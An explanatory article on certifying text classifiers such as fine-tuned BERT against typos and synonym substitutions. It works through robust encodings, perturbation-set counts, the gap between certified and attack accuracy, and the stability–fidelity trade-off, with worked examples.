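# Robust encodings and word clusters for certifying text classifiers against typos and synonym substitutions

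## What does it mean to guarantee a text classifier against word substitutions?

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed list of categories, such as spam or not spam for an email, or positive or negative for a film review. Classifiers based on neural networks do this accurately on ordinary text, but a misspelling or synonym in the right place can change their answer while a human reader barely notices. Spammers have misspelled words on purpose for decades. One response is to prove that, for a given sentence, no alteration of a specified kind leads to a wrong answer. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to obtain such proofs by replacing each word with a code shared by easily confused words, which reduces a vast number of altered sentences to a few inputs.

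A classifier f takes a sentence as a sequence of tokens x = (x₁, …, x_L), here words or misspelled words, and returns a label f(x). Neural networks compute with numbers, so many first turn each word into a word embedding, a list of perhaps 300 numbers that serve as its coordinates in a space. These coordinates come from statistics on which words occur near each other in large collections of text, so words with similar contexts end up close together.

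Most of the experiments on typos start from *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a Google language model trained on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, chiefly to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides. The base version has 110 million adjustable numbers. To make a classifier, researchers add an output layer and fine-tune the model, which means they continue training the whole network on labelled examples of the task. The tasks usually come from *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of nine English tests, of which Jones and colleagues use six. In SST-2, the task is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In MRPC and QQP, it is to decide whether two sentences or questions mean the same, in MNLI and RTE whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI whether a sentence contains the answer to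 a question.

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) had a program choose one character edit in each film review, which cut the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT from 90.3% to 45.8%, below chance. A second edit cut it to 24.6%. They attribute part of the weakness to the way BERT splits words into fragments, because almost every misspelling produces a different input and so gives an attacker many options to try. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 open models on realistic typing errors and found that both small and large models performed noticeably worse.

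### What the attacker may change

Any claim of robustness needs a list of the alterations that it covers. For a single word w, let B(w) be the set of tokens that the attacker may put in its place, normally including w itself. Jones and colleagues let the attacker choose independently for every word, so the altered versions of a sentence are all the possible combinations:

B(x) = { (x̃₁, …, x̃_L) : x̃ᵢ ∈ B(xᵢ) for every i }

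The perturbation set of x is the product of the sets B(x₁), …, B(x_L), where B(xᵢ) contains the allowed variants of word xᵢ. Its size is |B(x₁)| × … × |B(x_L)|. If every word has m variants, a sentence of L words has m^L versions.

For typos, Jones and colleagues limit the attacker to edit distance one, meaning that in each word the attacker may insert one lowercase letter, delete one letter, substitute one letter or swap two adjacent letters. The word's first and last characters must stay the same. For example, "the movie was miserable" may become "thae mvie wis misreable", which uses each of the four operations once, but not "th movie as miserable", because "th" has lost its last letter and "as" its first. The condition on the outer letters comes from reading studies in which people could still understand words with jumbled interiors as long as the ends stayed in place. Pruthi and colleagues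 had already adopted it, with tighter limits. Their attacker leaves very common words and words of fewer than four letters alone, and replaces a letter only with one next to it on the keyboard.

A word of n letters (at least three, with no two adjacent letters alike) allows 25n − 24 different insertions, n − 2 deletions, 25(n − 2) substitutions and n − 3 swaps. Counting the unaltered word, that makes 52n − 78 variants. "The" and "was" have 78 each, "movie" has 182 and "miserable" has 390. Multiplying these gives 431,842,320 variants of this four-word sentence, the same figure that Jones and colleagues give.

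For reviews in SST-2, they report an average of about 10⁹⁷ versions. If the attacker may alter at most two words per review, as in the earlier work by Pruthi and colleagues, the average is 5 million. Nearly all of that difference comes from the number of words the attacker may alter. Suppose a sentence has twenty words, each with 150 variants including the original. Altering at most two words gives about 4.2 million versions. This counts 190 pairs of words times 149 × 149 alternatives, plus a few thousand versions with one change or none. Allowing changes to all twenty words gives 150²⁰ versions, or roughly 3 × 10⁴³. An evaluator could run a classifier on all 4.2 million versions, but no computer could finish running it on 3 × 10⁴³.

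Synonyms fit the same scheme with a different B(w). The attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) takes a word's possible replacements from its nearest neighbours in an embedding space. Ordinary embeddings work poorly here because opposites tend to occur in the same contexts. In GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) introduced a correction that pulls known synonyms together and pushes known antonyms apart. After this correction, the five nearest neighbours are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The attack uses the corrected embeddings, and so does most of the work on defending against it. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and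 colleagues, 2019) writes the resulting set as Syn(w, δ, k), the k nearest words within distance δ of w. Some words in such a set may still not be synonyms, as "afford" suggests.

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allow up to eight neighbours per word and discard replacements that make the sentence much less probable according to a language model. They compare each replacement with the original sentence, so every position has its own list of options, regardless of what is substituted elsewhere. The 2018 attack compared each replacement with the partly altered sentence, so one substitution could permit or forbid another, and the allowed sentences did not form a product set. Under the 2019 rule, a word has at most nine options, including the original, which is far fewer than under the typo rule. But IMDB film reviews are long,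 so the median review has 10³¹ versions and the largest count is 10²⁷¹. Current work still uses a set of this form. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, require the correct label on every combination of nearest neighbours.

### Four kinds of accuracy

Suppose a test set contains sentences x with known correct labels y. Write 1[…] for a quantity that equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and let "mean" stand for the average over the test set. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered sentences that the classifier gets right:

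standard accuracy = mean of 1[f(x) = y]

Robust accuracy is the share of sentences that it gets right in every allowed version. A single failure among 10⁹⁷ versions is enough to make the minimum zero:

robust accuracy = mean of min over x̃ ∈ B(x) of 1[f(x̃) = y]

Since nobody can usually compute that minimum by enumeration, experimenters often run a search that looks for a damaging version and returns one candidate, a(x), from B(x). The result is attack accuracy:

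attack accuracy = mean of 1[f(a(x)) = y]

Certified accuracy approaches the same quantity from the other side. Let c(x, y) equal 1 if some procedure has proved that f(x̃) = y for every x̃ in B(x), and 0 otherwise:

certified accuracy = mean of c(x, y)

Such procedures commonly check a larger, simpler set that contains everything B(x) can produce. If nothing in the larger set leads to an error, nothing in B(x) does either. But an error in the larger set may not correspond to any sentence in B(x), so c(x, y) = 0 can mean that the classifier fails on some sentence in B(x) or only that the proof failed.

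For each sentence, c(x, y) ≤ min over x̃ ∈ B(x) of 1[f(x̃) = y] ≤ 1[f(a(x)) = y]. The first inequality holds because a valid proof covers all of B(x), so the minimum is 1 whenever c(x, y) is 1. The second holds because a(x) is in B(x), and the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any of its members. Averaging over sentences preserves both inequalities, so certified accuracy is at most robust accuracy, which is at most attack accuracy. Robust accuracy is also at most standard accuracy if B(x) contains x.

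An invented test set of ten sentences shows how the numbers come apart.

| Sentences | Unaltered sentence correct | Correct on the version the search returns | Correct on every allowed version | Proof succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 6 and 7 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 8 and 9 | yes | no | no | no |
| 10 | no | no | no | no |
| Accuracy | standard: 90% | attack: 70% | robust: 50% | certified: 40% |

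Sentence 5 is safe, but the proof method is too coarse to show it. Sentences 6 and 7 have damaging versions that the search missed. An evaluator who cannot enumerate B(x) knows only that robust accuracy is between 40% and 70%. A better search would lower the 70%, and a better proof method would raise the 40%, with no change to the classifier.

The interval between certified accuracy and attack accuracy can be very wide. On IMDB reviews, Jia and colleagues tested a network trained with data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the training sentences to the training data. Its certified accuracy was 0.3% and its attack accuracy 35.2%, so its robust accuracy could be anywhere between the two. A network of the same type that they trained with certification in mind had a certified accuracy of 74.2% and an attack accuracy of 75.0%.

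When a perturbation set is small enough to check in full, we can measure how much an attack overstates a classifier's robustness. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) allowed up to three typos per film review, with one possible replacement for each letter, a neighbour on the keyboard. The review "you 've seen them a million times ." has 26 letters, so it has 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 altered versions. The largest set in the test data had 1,436,026, which was still few enough to check. One of their classifiers was trained adversarially, meaning that each training step searched for the altered sentence that did the most damage to the current model, then trained the model on that sentence as well. Its accuracy was 79.0% on unaltered reviews and 74.9% against HotFlip, an attack that uses the network's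 gradients to pick characters to replace. When Huang and colleagues checked every version, the classifier was correct on all versions of 25.8% of the reviews.

The gap was much smaller for synonyms, 76.8% against 74.6%, where no review had more than 5,136 versions. This is consistent with a search missing more when there are more versions to check. It is also a reason to distrust a defence's results when they include only attack accuracy on sets as large as those in Jones and colleagues, where any search tests a negligible fraction of the versions. Robust encodings avoid this problem by leaving so few distinct inputs that one can compute robust accuracy itself.

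### What the guarantee covers

Such a proof applies to one classifier, one sentence and one perturbation set. If the set excludes deleting a word's last letter, the proof does not cover an attacker who does so. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) found typo defences effective only against attackers who obey such constraints. Perturbation sets can vary, and certified accuracies are comparable only if their sets are comparable. *CluCERT* (2025), which certifies large language models against word substitutions, reports certified accuracy separately for different numbers of altered words.

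The formulas also require the answer to be correct as well as unchanging. A classifier that labels every review positive never changes its answer, but its robust accuracy is 50% on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. *SAFER* (2020) likewise defines a model as certified robust on an input only if it predicts correctly for all allowed substitutions.

A certified accuracy of 74% means that for 74% of the test sentences, the classifier provably gives the correct label under every perturbation in the set. This is a reasonable estimate of the share for future sentences from the same source. A new sentence in actual use has no known label, so the same procedure can at best prove that the classifier's answer stays the same across the perturbation set, and that answer may be wrong.

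In actual use, the incoming sentence may already be the attacker's version x̃, with the original x unavailable. A proof that the classifier's answer is constant over B(x̃) then helps only if B(x̃) contains x. The typo rule ensures this for lowercase text, since the attacker can undo each permitted edit with another permitted edit. *SAFER* assumes the same symmetry for synonyms. Lists of nearest neighbours are not necessarily symmetric, because a word can be among the eight nearest to another without the reverse being true.

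Finally, the definitions assume that y is the right label for every text in B(x). Pruthi and colleagues tested this for their typos in a human study, where people recognized the original sentiment in 48 of 50 altered reviews that had fooled a classifier and in 49 of 50 unaltered ones. However, their attacks changed only a character or two per review, while the rule in Jones and colleagues permits an edit in every word, even one that produces a different real word, such as "lived" for "loved". Some of the 10⁹⁷ versions of a review probably no longer express its opinion, but a classifier proven robust on that review must still give them the original label.

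## How does an encoding reduce billions of altered sentences to a few that can be checked?

*SAFER* points out that, without extra structure, certifying a sentence means examining every version in B(x). A robust encoding supplies that structure by turning most of the altered sentences into duplicates before the neural network receives them, so the network needs to run only once for each distinct input.

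Jones and colleagues split the classifier f into two parts:

f(x) = g(α(x))

The encoding function α turns each sentence into a code, and the classifier g assigns a label to the code. The developer first builds α from a list of frequent words and the typos the attacker may make, then leaves it fixed. To train g, the developer replaces every training sentence with its code, keeps the label and trains in the ordinary way, with no altered sentences in the data and no special training objective. Since α does not depend on g, one encoding can serve several tasks, and g can be a network of any design.

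In these experiments g is BERT, which takes English words as input, so Jones and colleagues use the most frequent word in each cluster as its code. If "fin" and "fen" share a cluster, for example, g receives "fin" for both words and for every misspelling that α assigns to that cluster. A token that is neither in the vocabulary nor a typo of a vocabulary word becomes the marker that BERT uses for a hidden word.

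### From the codes of words to the codes of a sentence

The encoding works word by word. Write π for the function that gives each token its encoded token:

α(x) = (π(x₁), …, π(x_L))

The codes that an attacker can reach from a single word w, and from a whole sentence x, are

B_π(w) = { π(w̃) : w̃ ∈ B(w) }

B_α(x) = { α(x̃) : x̃ ∈ B(x) }

Listing B_π(w) is easy, because a typical word has at most a few hundred variants. Listing B_α(x) straight from its definition is hopeless when B(x) has 10⁹⁷ members. But there is a shortcut:

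B_α(x) = B_π(x₁) × … × B_π(x_L)

Let x̃ be any altered sentence in B(x). Position i of its code is π(x̃ᵢ), and x̃ᵢ is in B(xᵢ), so the code belongs to the product on the right. Conversely, let (z₁, …, z_L) be any sequence in that product. Each zᵢ is the code of some variant of xᵢ. The attacker chooses independently for every word, so the sentence made of these variants is in B(x), and its code is (z₁, …, z_L). The two sets are therefore equal, and the number of reachable codes of a sentence is the product of the numbers for its words.

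By the counts given earlier, the words in "the movie was fun" have 78, 182, 78 and 78 variants, so the sentence has 86,368,464 versions. Suppose the clusters map these variants to only the following codes.

| Word | Variants | Reachable codes |
|---|---|---|
| the | 78 | the |
| movie | 182 | movie, move |
| was | 78 | was |
| fun | 78 | fun, fan, fin |

For "the" to have a single code, "tie" and "toe" must share it, since each is one substitution away. "Movie" has two codes here because deleting the "i" gives "move", which we suppose is in another cluster. The sentence then has 1 × 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 reachable codes:

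- the movie was fun
- the movie was fan
- the movie was fin
- the move was fun
- the move was fan
- the move was fin

Finding the possible encoded sentences takes 78 + 182 + 78 + 78 = 416 lookups in π, and checking them takes six runs of g. The number of lookups grows with the sum of the words' variant counts, not their product. An evaluator can do the lookups in advance because B_π(w) is the same in every sentence that contains w.

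The derivation assumes that the attacker alters each word independently and that α encodes each word independently. If α used context, the code of one word could depend on typos in its neighbours, and looking up each word separately would no longer give all the codes. Jones and colleagues mention this problem for spelling correctors, which do use context. A corrector sometimes picks the wrong word, and checking whether any typo causes a damaging mistake requires searching all the altered sentences.

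Pruthi and colleagues had already proposed measuring how many different inputs an attacker can produce by the sensitivity of a word recognizer, a model that guesses the intended words. Sensitivity is the number of distinct inputs that the classifier receives across a set of altered sentences, divided by the number of those sentences, then averaged over the test data. In the example above, that ratio would be 6 in 86 million. But a low sensitivity can still leave too many inputs to check. With 10⁹⁷ versions, even a ratio of one in a trillion leaves 10⁸⁵ inputs.

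### Why the check is exact

All altered sentences with the same code get the same label, so the minimum in the definition of robust accuracy can run over codes:

min over x̃ ∈ B(x) of 1[g(α(x̃)) = y] = min over z ∈ B_α(x) of 1[g(z) = y]

The evaluator runs g on every reachable code and counts the sentence as robust if all the labels are correct. Averaging over the test set gives the exact robust accuracy rather than a bound. Each reachable code comes from at least one allowed sentence, so a wrong label always means that the classifier fails on an allowed sentence. For example, if g labels "the move was fin" negative, the evaluator has a sentence that makes the classifier fail.

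When B_α(x) has only one member, g receives the same input for every version of the sentence, so f must give them all the same label. This is true for any g, even an untrained one, so we know without running g that the attacker cannot change the label. Whether the label is correct does depend on g, but the single run that measures standard accuracy also checks this.

Jones and colleagues also consider an attacker who can put the interior letters of each word in any order, so that "movie" may become "mivoe", but cannot change any letters. They encode each word as its first letter, its interior letters in alphabetical order and its last letter, which gives the same code for all these versions. Every sentence then has exactly one reachable code, so standard and robust accuracy are equal, at an average of 81.4%.

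### A short list instead of a ball

Much of the work on certification, especially for images, describes the attacker with a norm, which measures the size of a change. The guarantee then covers a ball, meaning every input within some distance of x. *CluCERT* applies this to text by counting the words in which two sentences differ. Its certified radius is a number of words that can be changed while provably leaving the answer the same.

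An encoding instead limits the attacker to the codes in B_α(x), even if every word is changed. These codes need not be close to each other. "Movie" and "move" may lie far apart in BERT's embedding space, and g may produce completely different outputs for them. The check still works because it requires only a short list of codes, not that a small change in the input have a small effect on the output. The drawback is that there is no radius to report.

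Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) used a similar method for images in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*. They replaced each pixel with the nearest of a fixed set of values. They then listed the values each pixel could take after an attack and ran the classifier on every combination. If an image had too many combinations to enumerate (the limit ranged from about 34 million to about a billion), they counted it as a failure.

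On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, two values are enough because nearly all pixels are close to black or white. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the range from black to white, Chen and colleagues certified 96.43% of the test images, and only 1.3% had too many combinations to check. When the limit was a fifth of the range, 74.38% had too many, and the certified share fell to 24.96%. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used 300 values, and the median image had about 300²⁷⁶ reachable combinations. The colours in photographs do not form well-separated groups, so a slight change moves many pixels to a different value.

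### How many codes sentences have in practice

The same could have happened with text, since many English words are one or two letters apart. Jones and colleagues counted the reachable codes in their six tasks for two ways of grouping a vocabulary of 100,000 words. Connected components give one code to all words linked by a chain of shared typos, while agglomerative clusters keep some of those words apart to preserve more meaning. The table gives the percentage of test examples with exactly one reachable code.

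| Task | Connected components | Agglomerative clusters |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 86.9 | 65.6 |
| MRPC | 71.6 | 50.0 |
| QQP | 72.7 | 62.7 |
| MNLI | 45.3 | 35.4 |
| QNLI | 54.6 | 36.6 |
| RTE | 40.4 | 25.2 |
| Average | 61.9 | 45.9 |

For almost two thirds of the reviews in SST-2, agglomerative clusters map all the altered versions to a single code. Most of the remaining reviews have only a few codes. Jones and colleagues report that most inputs have fewer than nine codes on both SST-2 and RTE, the datasets with the highest and lowest shares of single-code inputs.

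Some of the difference between tasks is probably due to input length. SST-2 inputs are single sentences from reviews, while each RTE input combines a passage with a second sentence. If each word independently had a 98% chance of having only one code, 67% of twenty-word inputs would have only one code, compared with 30% of sixty-word inputs.

Connected components fall short of 100%, which Jones and colleagues attribute to words outside the vocabulary. Any two vocabulary words that share a typo also share a code, but this does not hold for other words. Most misspellings of a rare surname, for example, may resemble no vocabulary word and become the hidden-word marker, but one may be a typo of a common word and take that word's code, so the surname has two reachable codes.

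These shares also limit how much typos can reduce accuracy. If all versions of a sentence have the same code, g gives them all the same label, so only sentences with several codes can contribute to the gap between standard and robust accuracy. With agglomerative clusters on SST-2, 34.4% of the reviews have several codes. The actual gap was 2.4 percentage points, so g usually gave the same label to all the codes of such a review.

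The list of codes can still be very long, since fourteen words with two codes each give 16,384 combinations. To keep the computation manageable, Jones and colleagues assume that the attacker succeeds whenever an example has more than 10,000 codes, which happened for 0.009% of the test examples. Their robust accuracy is therefore a lower bound, at most 0.009 percentage points below the exact figure. By contrast, the corresponding rule for images decided the result for most of MNIST once the attacker could change pixels by a fifth of their range.

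### Attackers who may alter only a few words

So far the attacker could alter every word. Now suppose the attacker can alter at most b words, as in the attacks by Pruthi and colleagues, where b was one or two. The perturbation set is then no longer a product, because whether the attacker can alter one word depends on how many others have been altered. The check is still exact, because the reachable codes are exactly the members of B_α(x) that differ from α(x) in at most b positions. An unaltered word keeps its code, so altering b words changes at most b positions. Conversely, the attacker can produce any member of B_α(x) that differs in at most b positions by altering only the words in those positions.

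If an attacker can change only one word of "the movie was fun", the sentence can have four codes: the original, one with "move", one with "fan" and one with "fin". An attacker who can change two words can produce all six possible codes. Changing more words adds nothing, because the other two words have only one code each. In general, if k words in a sentence have more than one code, an attacker who can change k words can produce every code that an attacker with no limit can.

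The small number of codes per input helps explain a result from Jones and colleagues. On each of the six tasks, an attacker who alters only four words can lower accuracy to the robust accuracy for unlimited typos. Most inputs in SST-2 and RTE have fewer than nine codes, so at most three of their words can have more than one code, since four such words would give at least sixteen combinations. For these inputs, altering a fourth word cannot produce a new code. The result applies to classifiers with these encodings. For BERT on its own, almost every typo produces a new input, so further typos may continue to lower accuracy.

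Jones and colleagues present their exact treatment of budgets as an advantage over earlier certification methods, which handled each word independently and so gave no better guarantee against an attacker with a small budget. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) showed that methods based on bounds can also account for budgets. Its method bounds the network's output by a linear function of the word embeddings, so each replacement changes the bound independently of the others. An algorithm then goes through the sentence word by word and tracks the worst total for each number of replacements.

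A sentiment classifier with ordinary training, built on the same type of network as BERT, had a guaranteed accuracy on SST-2 of 65.0% against one synonym substitution and 38.7% against six. These figures are lower bounds, so its actual accuracy against substitutions may be higher. After training for certification, the guaranteed accuracy was 77.4% against either one or six substitutions.

### Checking a sentence that may already be altered

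A user who receives x̃, which may be an attacker's version of an original sentence x, can list the reachable codes of x̃ and run g on each. As long as x is in B(x̃), any attack that changes the answer makes at least two of the labels from g differ, so if the labels all agree, f(x) = f(x̃).

When edits work in only one direction, the user needs a different set. Suppose that the attacker may delete letters but not insert them, and that "mvie" arrives. Its own variants are "mvie" and shorter strings, so a check over B(mvie) never tests "movie". Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, call the set that the user should check the inverse ball:

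B⁻¹(x̃) = { x : x̃ ∈ B(x) }

This set contains every original that the attacker could have turned into x̃. If the attacker deletes, the set consists of the results of insertions into x̃. If the attack rule is symmetric, the set equals B(x̃).

The inverse set is also a product over words, so the user can list the codes of the possible originals for each received token and combine them as before. Jones and colleagues give the example of "aet", which could be a typo of "at" or "abet". Their encoding treats it as "at", the more frequent word. If "abet" has a different code, the user runs g with both codes. If the labels agree, the label is the same whichever of the two words the writer meant.

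A sentence can pass the check even if someone has altered it, because with an encoding, any received sentence that has only one reachable code passes. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that altered inputs can pass certificates in general.

Failing the check also does not show that there was an attack. An unaltered sentence fails if g gives different labels to its reachable codes, and an altered one can fail even though the attack did not change its label. Suppose an attacker changes "movie" to "move". One more edit can turn "move" into "more", "mode" or "mole", none of which is one edit away from "movie". The received sentence may therefore have more reachable codes than the original, and g may mislabel one of the extra ones. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the usual practice as using the prediction when the certificate holds and abstaining otherwise. A user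 who follows this practice would then discard a correct answer even though the classifier was robust on the original sentence.

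## What must an encoding keep and what must it discard?

An encoding that gives every sentence the same code has only one reachable code per sentence, but g then receives the same input for every review and can only return one label. Giving every word its own code keeps all the information in correctly spelled text, but it leaves the attacker many codes to choose from. For example, the string "aut" is a typo of both "at" and "aunt". It can share a code with only one of them, so the attacker can change the code of the other by replacing that word with "aut".

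Jones and colleagues say an encoding needs two properties, stability and fidelity. Stability is high when the allowed alterations of an input produce few different codes, ideally one. Fidelity is high when a classifier that receives only codes is still accurate on unaltered text. Useful encodings fall between a single code for everything, which maximizes stability, and a separate code for every word, which maximizes fidelity.

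*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) had set similar requirements for numerical features of data such as images. A feature should barely change when an attacker moves a data point a short distance, and it should vary across the dataset, so it cannot be constant. Suppose the data form two groups, with points at most 4ε apart within a group and at least 10ε apart between groups, and the attacker can move each point by up to ε. After any attack, points in the same group are still within 6ε of each other, and points in different groups are at least 8ε apart. A feature that gives each group its own value can therefore stay the same under any attack while still varying across the dataset. English words are harder to encode because they do not form such well-separated groups.

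### The two formulas

Let the vocabulary be w₁, …, w_N, and let ρ(wᵢ) be the frequency of wᵢ as a share of all vocabulary words in ordinary text, so that the frequencies add up to 1. Let C be a way of dividing the vocabulary into clusters, each with its own code. As before, B_π(wᵢ) is the set of codes that an attacker can reach from wᵢ, and |B_π(wᵢ)| is the number of codes in it. Jones and colleagues define

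Stab(C) = − Σᵢ ρ(wᵢ) |B_π(wᵢ)|

The sum is the average number of reachable codes per word of running text. The minus sign makes higher values better, and Stab reaches its maximum of −1 when every word has exactly one code. Because of the weights, a second code for "the" lowers Stab far more than a second code for "abet".

Stab is only a rough guide to how many sentences have a single code, because it is an average over words, while the number of inputs to check for a sentence is the product of its words' code counts. Stab is −1.1 if one word in ten has two codes and the rest have one, and also if one word in a hundred has eleven codes and the rest have one. If words occur independently, 12% of twenty-word sentences have a single code in the first case and 82% in the second.

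For fidelity, Jones and colleagues represent each word wᵢ by an indicator vector vᵢ, a list of N numbers with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. They could have used word embeddings, but chose indicator vectors to avoid further assumptions. They then represent each cluster C_j by the average of its words' vectors, weighted by frequency:

μ_j = Σ ρ(wᵢ) vᵢ / Σ ρ(wᵢ), with both sums over the words in C_j

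The weights reflect what happens in training. If "at" and "abet" share a code, almost every training sentence with that code originally contained "at", so g learns to treat the code much as it would treat "at". Sentences with "at" hardly suffer, while sentences with "abet" do. Fidelity is then

Fid(C) = − Σᵢ ρ(wᵢ) ‖vᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

Here c(i) is the number of the cluster that contains wᵢ, and ‖vᵢ − μ_c(i)‖² is the squared distance between the word's vector and its cluster's average. A word alone in its cluster is equal to the average and contributes nothing, so the maximum of Fid is 0. If two words with frequencies a and b form a cluster, the loss is 2ab/(a + b). This is never more than twice the frequency of the rarer word, so Fid drops only slightly when a rare word joins a frequent one, and much more when two frequent words are merged.

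Suppose a vocabulary has three words, with invented frequencies of 0.60 for "at", 0.35 for "about" and 0.05 for "abet". "At" and "abet" share the typo "aet", "abet" and "about" share "abot", and "at" and "about" share none. Each shared typo takes the code of the more frequent word, as in the encoding by Jones and colleagues.

| Clusters | Codes for "at", "about", "abet" | Stab | Fid |
|---|---|---|---|
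| each word separate | 1, 1, 3 | −1.10 | 0 |
| "abet" with "about" | 1, 1, 2 | −1.05 | −0.09 |
| all three together | 1, 1, 1 | −1.00 | −0.52 |

Putting "abet" in the same cluster as "about" raises Stab by 0.05 and lowers Fid by 0.09. Adding "at" to that cluster raises Stab by another 0.05 but lowers Fid by 0.43, because the frequent words "about" and "at" become indistinguishable.

To choose between such clusterings, Jones and colleagues combine the two scores:

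Φ(C) = γ Fid(C) + (1 − γ) Stab(C)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of fidelity. Their text describes the aim as minimizing Φ, but higher values of both scores are better, so the aim must be to maximize it. With γ = 0.3, the value in their main experiments, the three rows of the table score −0.770, −0.761 and −0.855, so the second row, which puts "abet" with "about", is the best. On SST-2, raising γ from 0 increased standard accuracy but widened the gap between standard and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy first rose and then fell.

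### One encoding for several tasks

The information a classifier needs depends on its task. Jones and colleagues illustrate this with whole numbers. If the task is to predict n mod 2, the remainder when n is divided by 2, then 2 and 6 can share a code because both leave 0. If the task is to predict n mod 3, they need different codes because 2 leaves 2 and 6 leaves 0. An encoding that keeps n mod 6 works for both tasks but needs six codes instead of two or three. Similarly, a shared code for "horse" and "house" hardly matters for the sentiment of a film review, but it can hide the difference between a question about buying a horse and one about buying a house.

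A developer who wants to reuse one encoding across tasks cannot fit it to the labels of a single task. Jones and colleagues instead assume a single distribution of text that covers the inputs of many tasks, and try to give different sentences from it different codes. Fid therefore contains word frequencies but no labels. This choice is cautious because it penalizes the loss of any distinction between words, even a distinction that no task needs.

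*Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) works out what a code must contain when all we know about future tasks is that certain changes to the input never affect the labels. Inputs that these changes can turn into each other form an equivalence class. The ideal code, called a maximal invariant, is the same for two inputs exactly when they belong to the same class. The hardest task is to name the class, and a code sufficient for that is sufficient for every other task. For example, if the order of 1,000 fair coin tosses never matters, the number of heads is enough. Storing it takes about 6 bits on average, compared with 1,000 bits for the full sequence.

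The encoding for scrambled words in the previous section is ideal in this sense, because two words have the same code exactly when an attacker can rearrange one into the other. Single-letter typos do not allow such an encoding. In the example above, "at" overlaps with "abet" and "abet" with "about", but "at" does not overlap with "about", so overlap does not divide the vocabulary into equivalence classes. An encoding must either merge some words that have no typo in common or leave some words with several codes.

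The hardest task also gives Fid a concrete meaning. Suppose someone draws a word at random in proportion to its frequency and reveals only its code, and a guesser then draws a word from the same cluster in the same way. The guess is wrong with probability exactly −Fid, which is 51.5% in the table row where all three words are together. Always guessing the cluster's most frequent word lowers the error, here to 40%, but never by more than half. When Fid is high, the original word can therefore usually be recovered from its code, so any task that a classifier can do with the original words is mostly possible with the codes.

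The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) calls fidelity a proxy for expected performance on later tasks, but fidelity doesn't take meaning into account. With indicator vectors, all words are equally far apart, so merging "good" with "bad" has the same effect on fidelity as merging "good" with a synonym as frequent as "bad". *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a measure for embeddings that does take meaning into account. The user lists edits that preserve a text's meaning, such as synonym replacements and harmless typos, and edits that change it, such as a negation or a different quantity. The selective gap is the smallest squared distance that any meaning-changing edit moves the embedding, minus the largest squared distance that any meaning-preserving edit moves it. If the gap is positive, every listed edit that changes the meaning moves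 the embedding further than every listed edit that preserves it.

There is some evidence that classifiers can become too insensitive. In experiments on QQP and MRPC, *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) found that models more robust to synonym substitutions were more likely to keep their old answer when an antonym substitution should have changed the label. It found a similar trade-off for added or removed negations on QQP, but no significant one on MNLI. These models became robust through training rather than an encoding. An encoding that merges two antonyms would make the problem worse, because no classifier using it could tell them apart.

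### The price of robustness

In *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020) work out how much accuracy a classifier must give up to be robust. Their answer applies to any type of input, though they use it for software that identifies who wrote a piece of source code. An attacker can disguise the author by rewriting the code without changing what it does, for example by turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop. Their defence, normalize-and-predict, converts every input to a normal form and then trains and classifies on normal forms only. This is the same design as f(x) = g(α(x)), where α(x) is the normal form.

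The possible inputs form a graph, with an arrow from x to z whenever the attacker can turn x into z in one step. The attacker may take any number of steps. A component consists of all the inputs that are connected to one another by arrows, regardless of direction. Wang and colleagues observe that a classifier is robust at every input in a component exactly when it gives them all the same label. If the labels are all the same, the attacker cannot change the label, because no arrow leads out of the component. If two inputs have different labels, some arrow on the path between them joins two inputs with different labels, and the attacker can change the label by following that arrow.

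The most accurate classifier of this kind gives each component its likeliest label, so the best possible accuracy is

Acc* = Σ_C max_l Σ_{x ∈ C} μ(x) η(x, l)

The outer sum runs over the components C, and the maximum over the labels l. The mass μ(x) is the probability that input x occurs, and η(x, l) is the probability that its label is l. The paper defines η this way in words but writes it as Pr(y ≠ l | x), which is the probability that the label is not l. The formula gives an accuracy only with the definition in words. Labels can be uncertain because two people may judge the same short review differently, or because two different programs may look identical to a detector.

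Suppose there are only two inputs, x and z. Input x occurs with probability 0.6 and is positive with probability 0.9, while z occurs with probability 0.4 and is positive with probability 0.2.

| Input | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| z | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| x and z together | 0.62 | 0.38 |

If x and z are in separate components, the best classifier labels x positive and z negative, and its accuracy is 54% + 32% = 86%. If they are in the same component, it must give both the same label. The better label is positive, which gives 62% accuracy, so robustness lowers accuracy by 24 percentage points.

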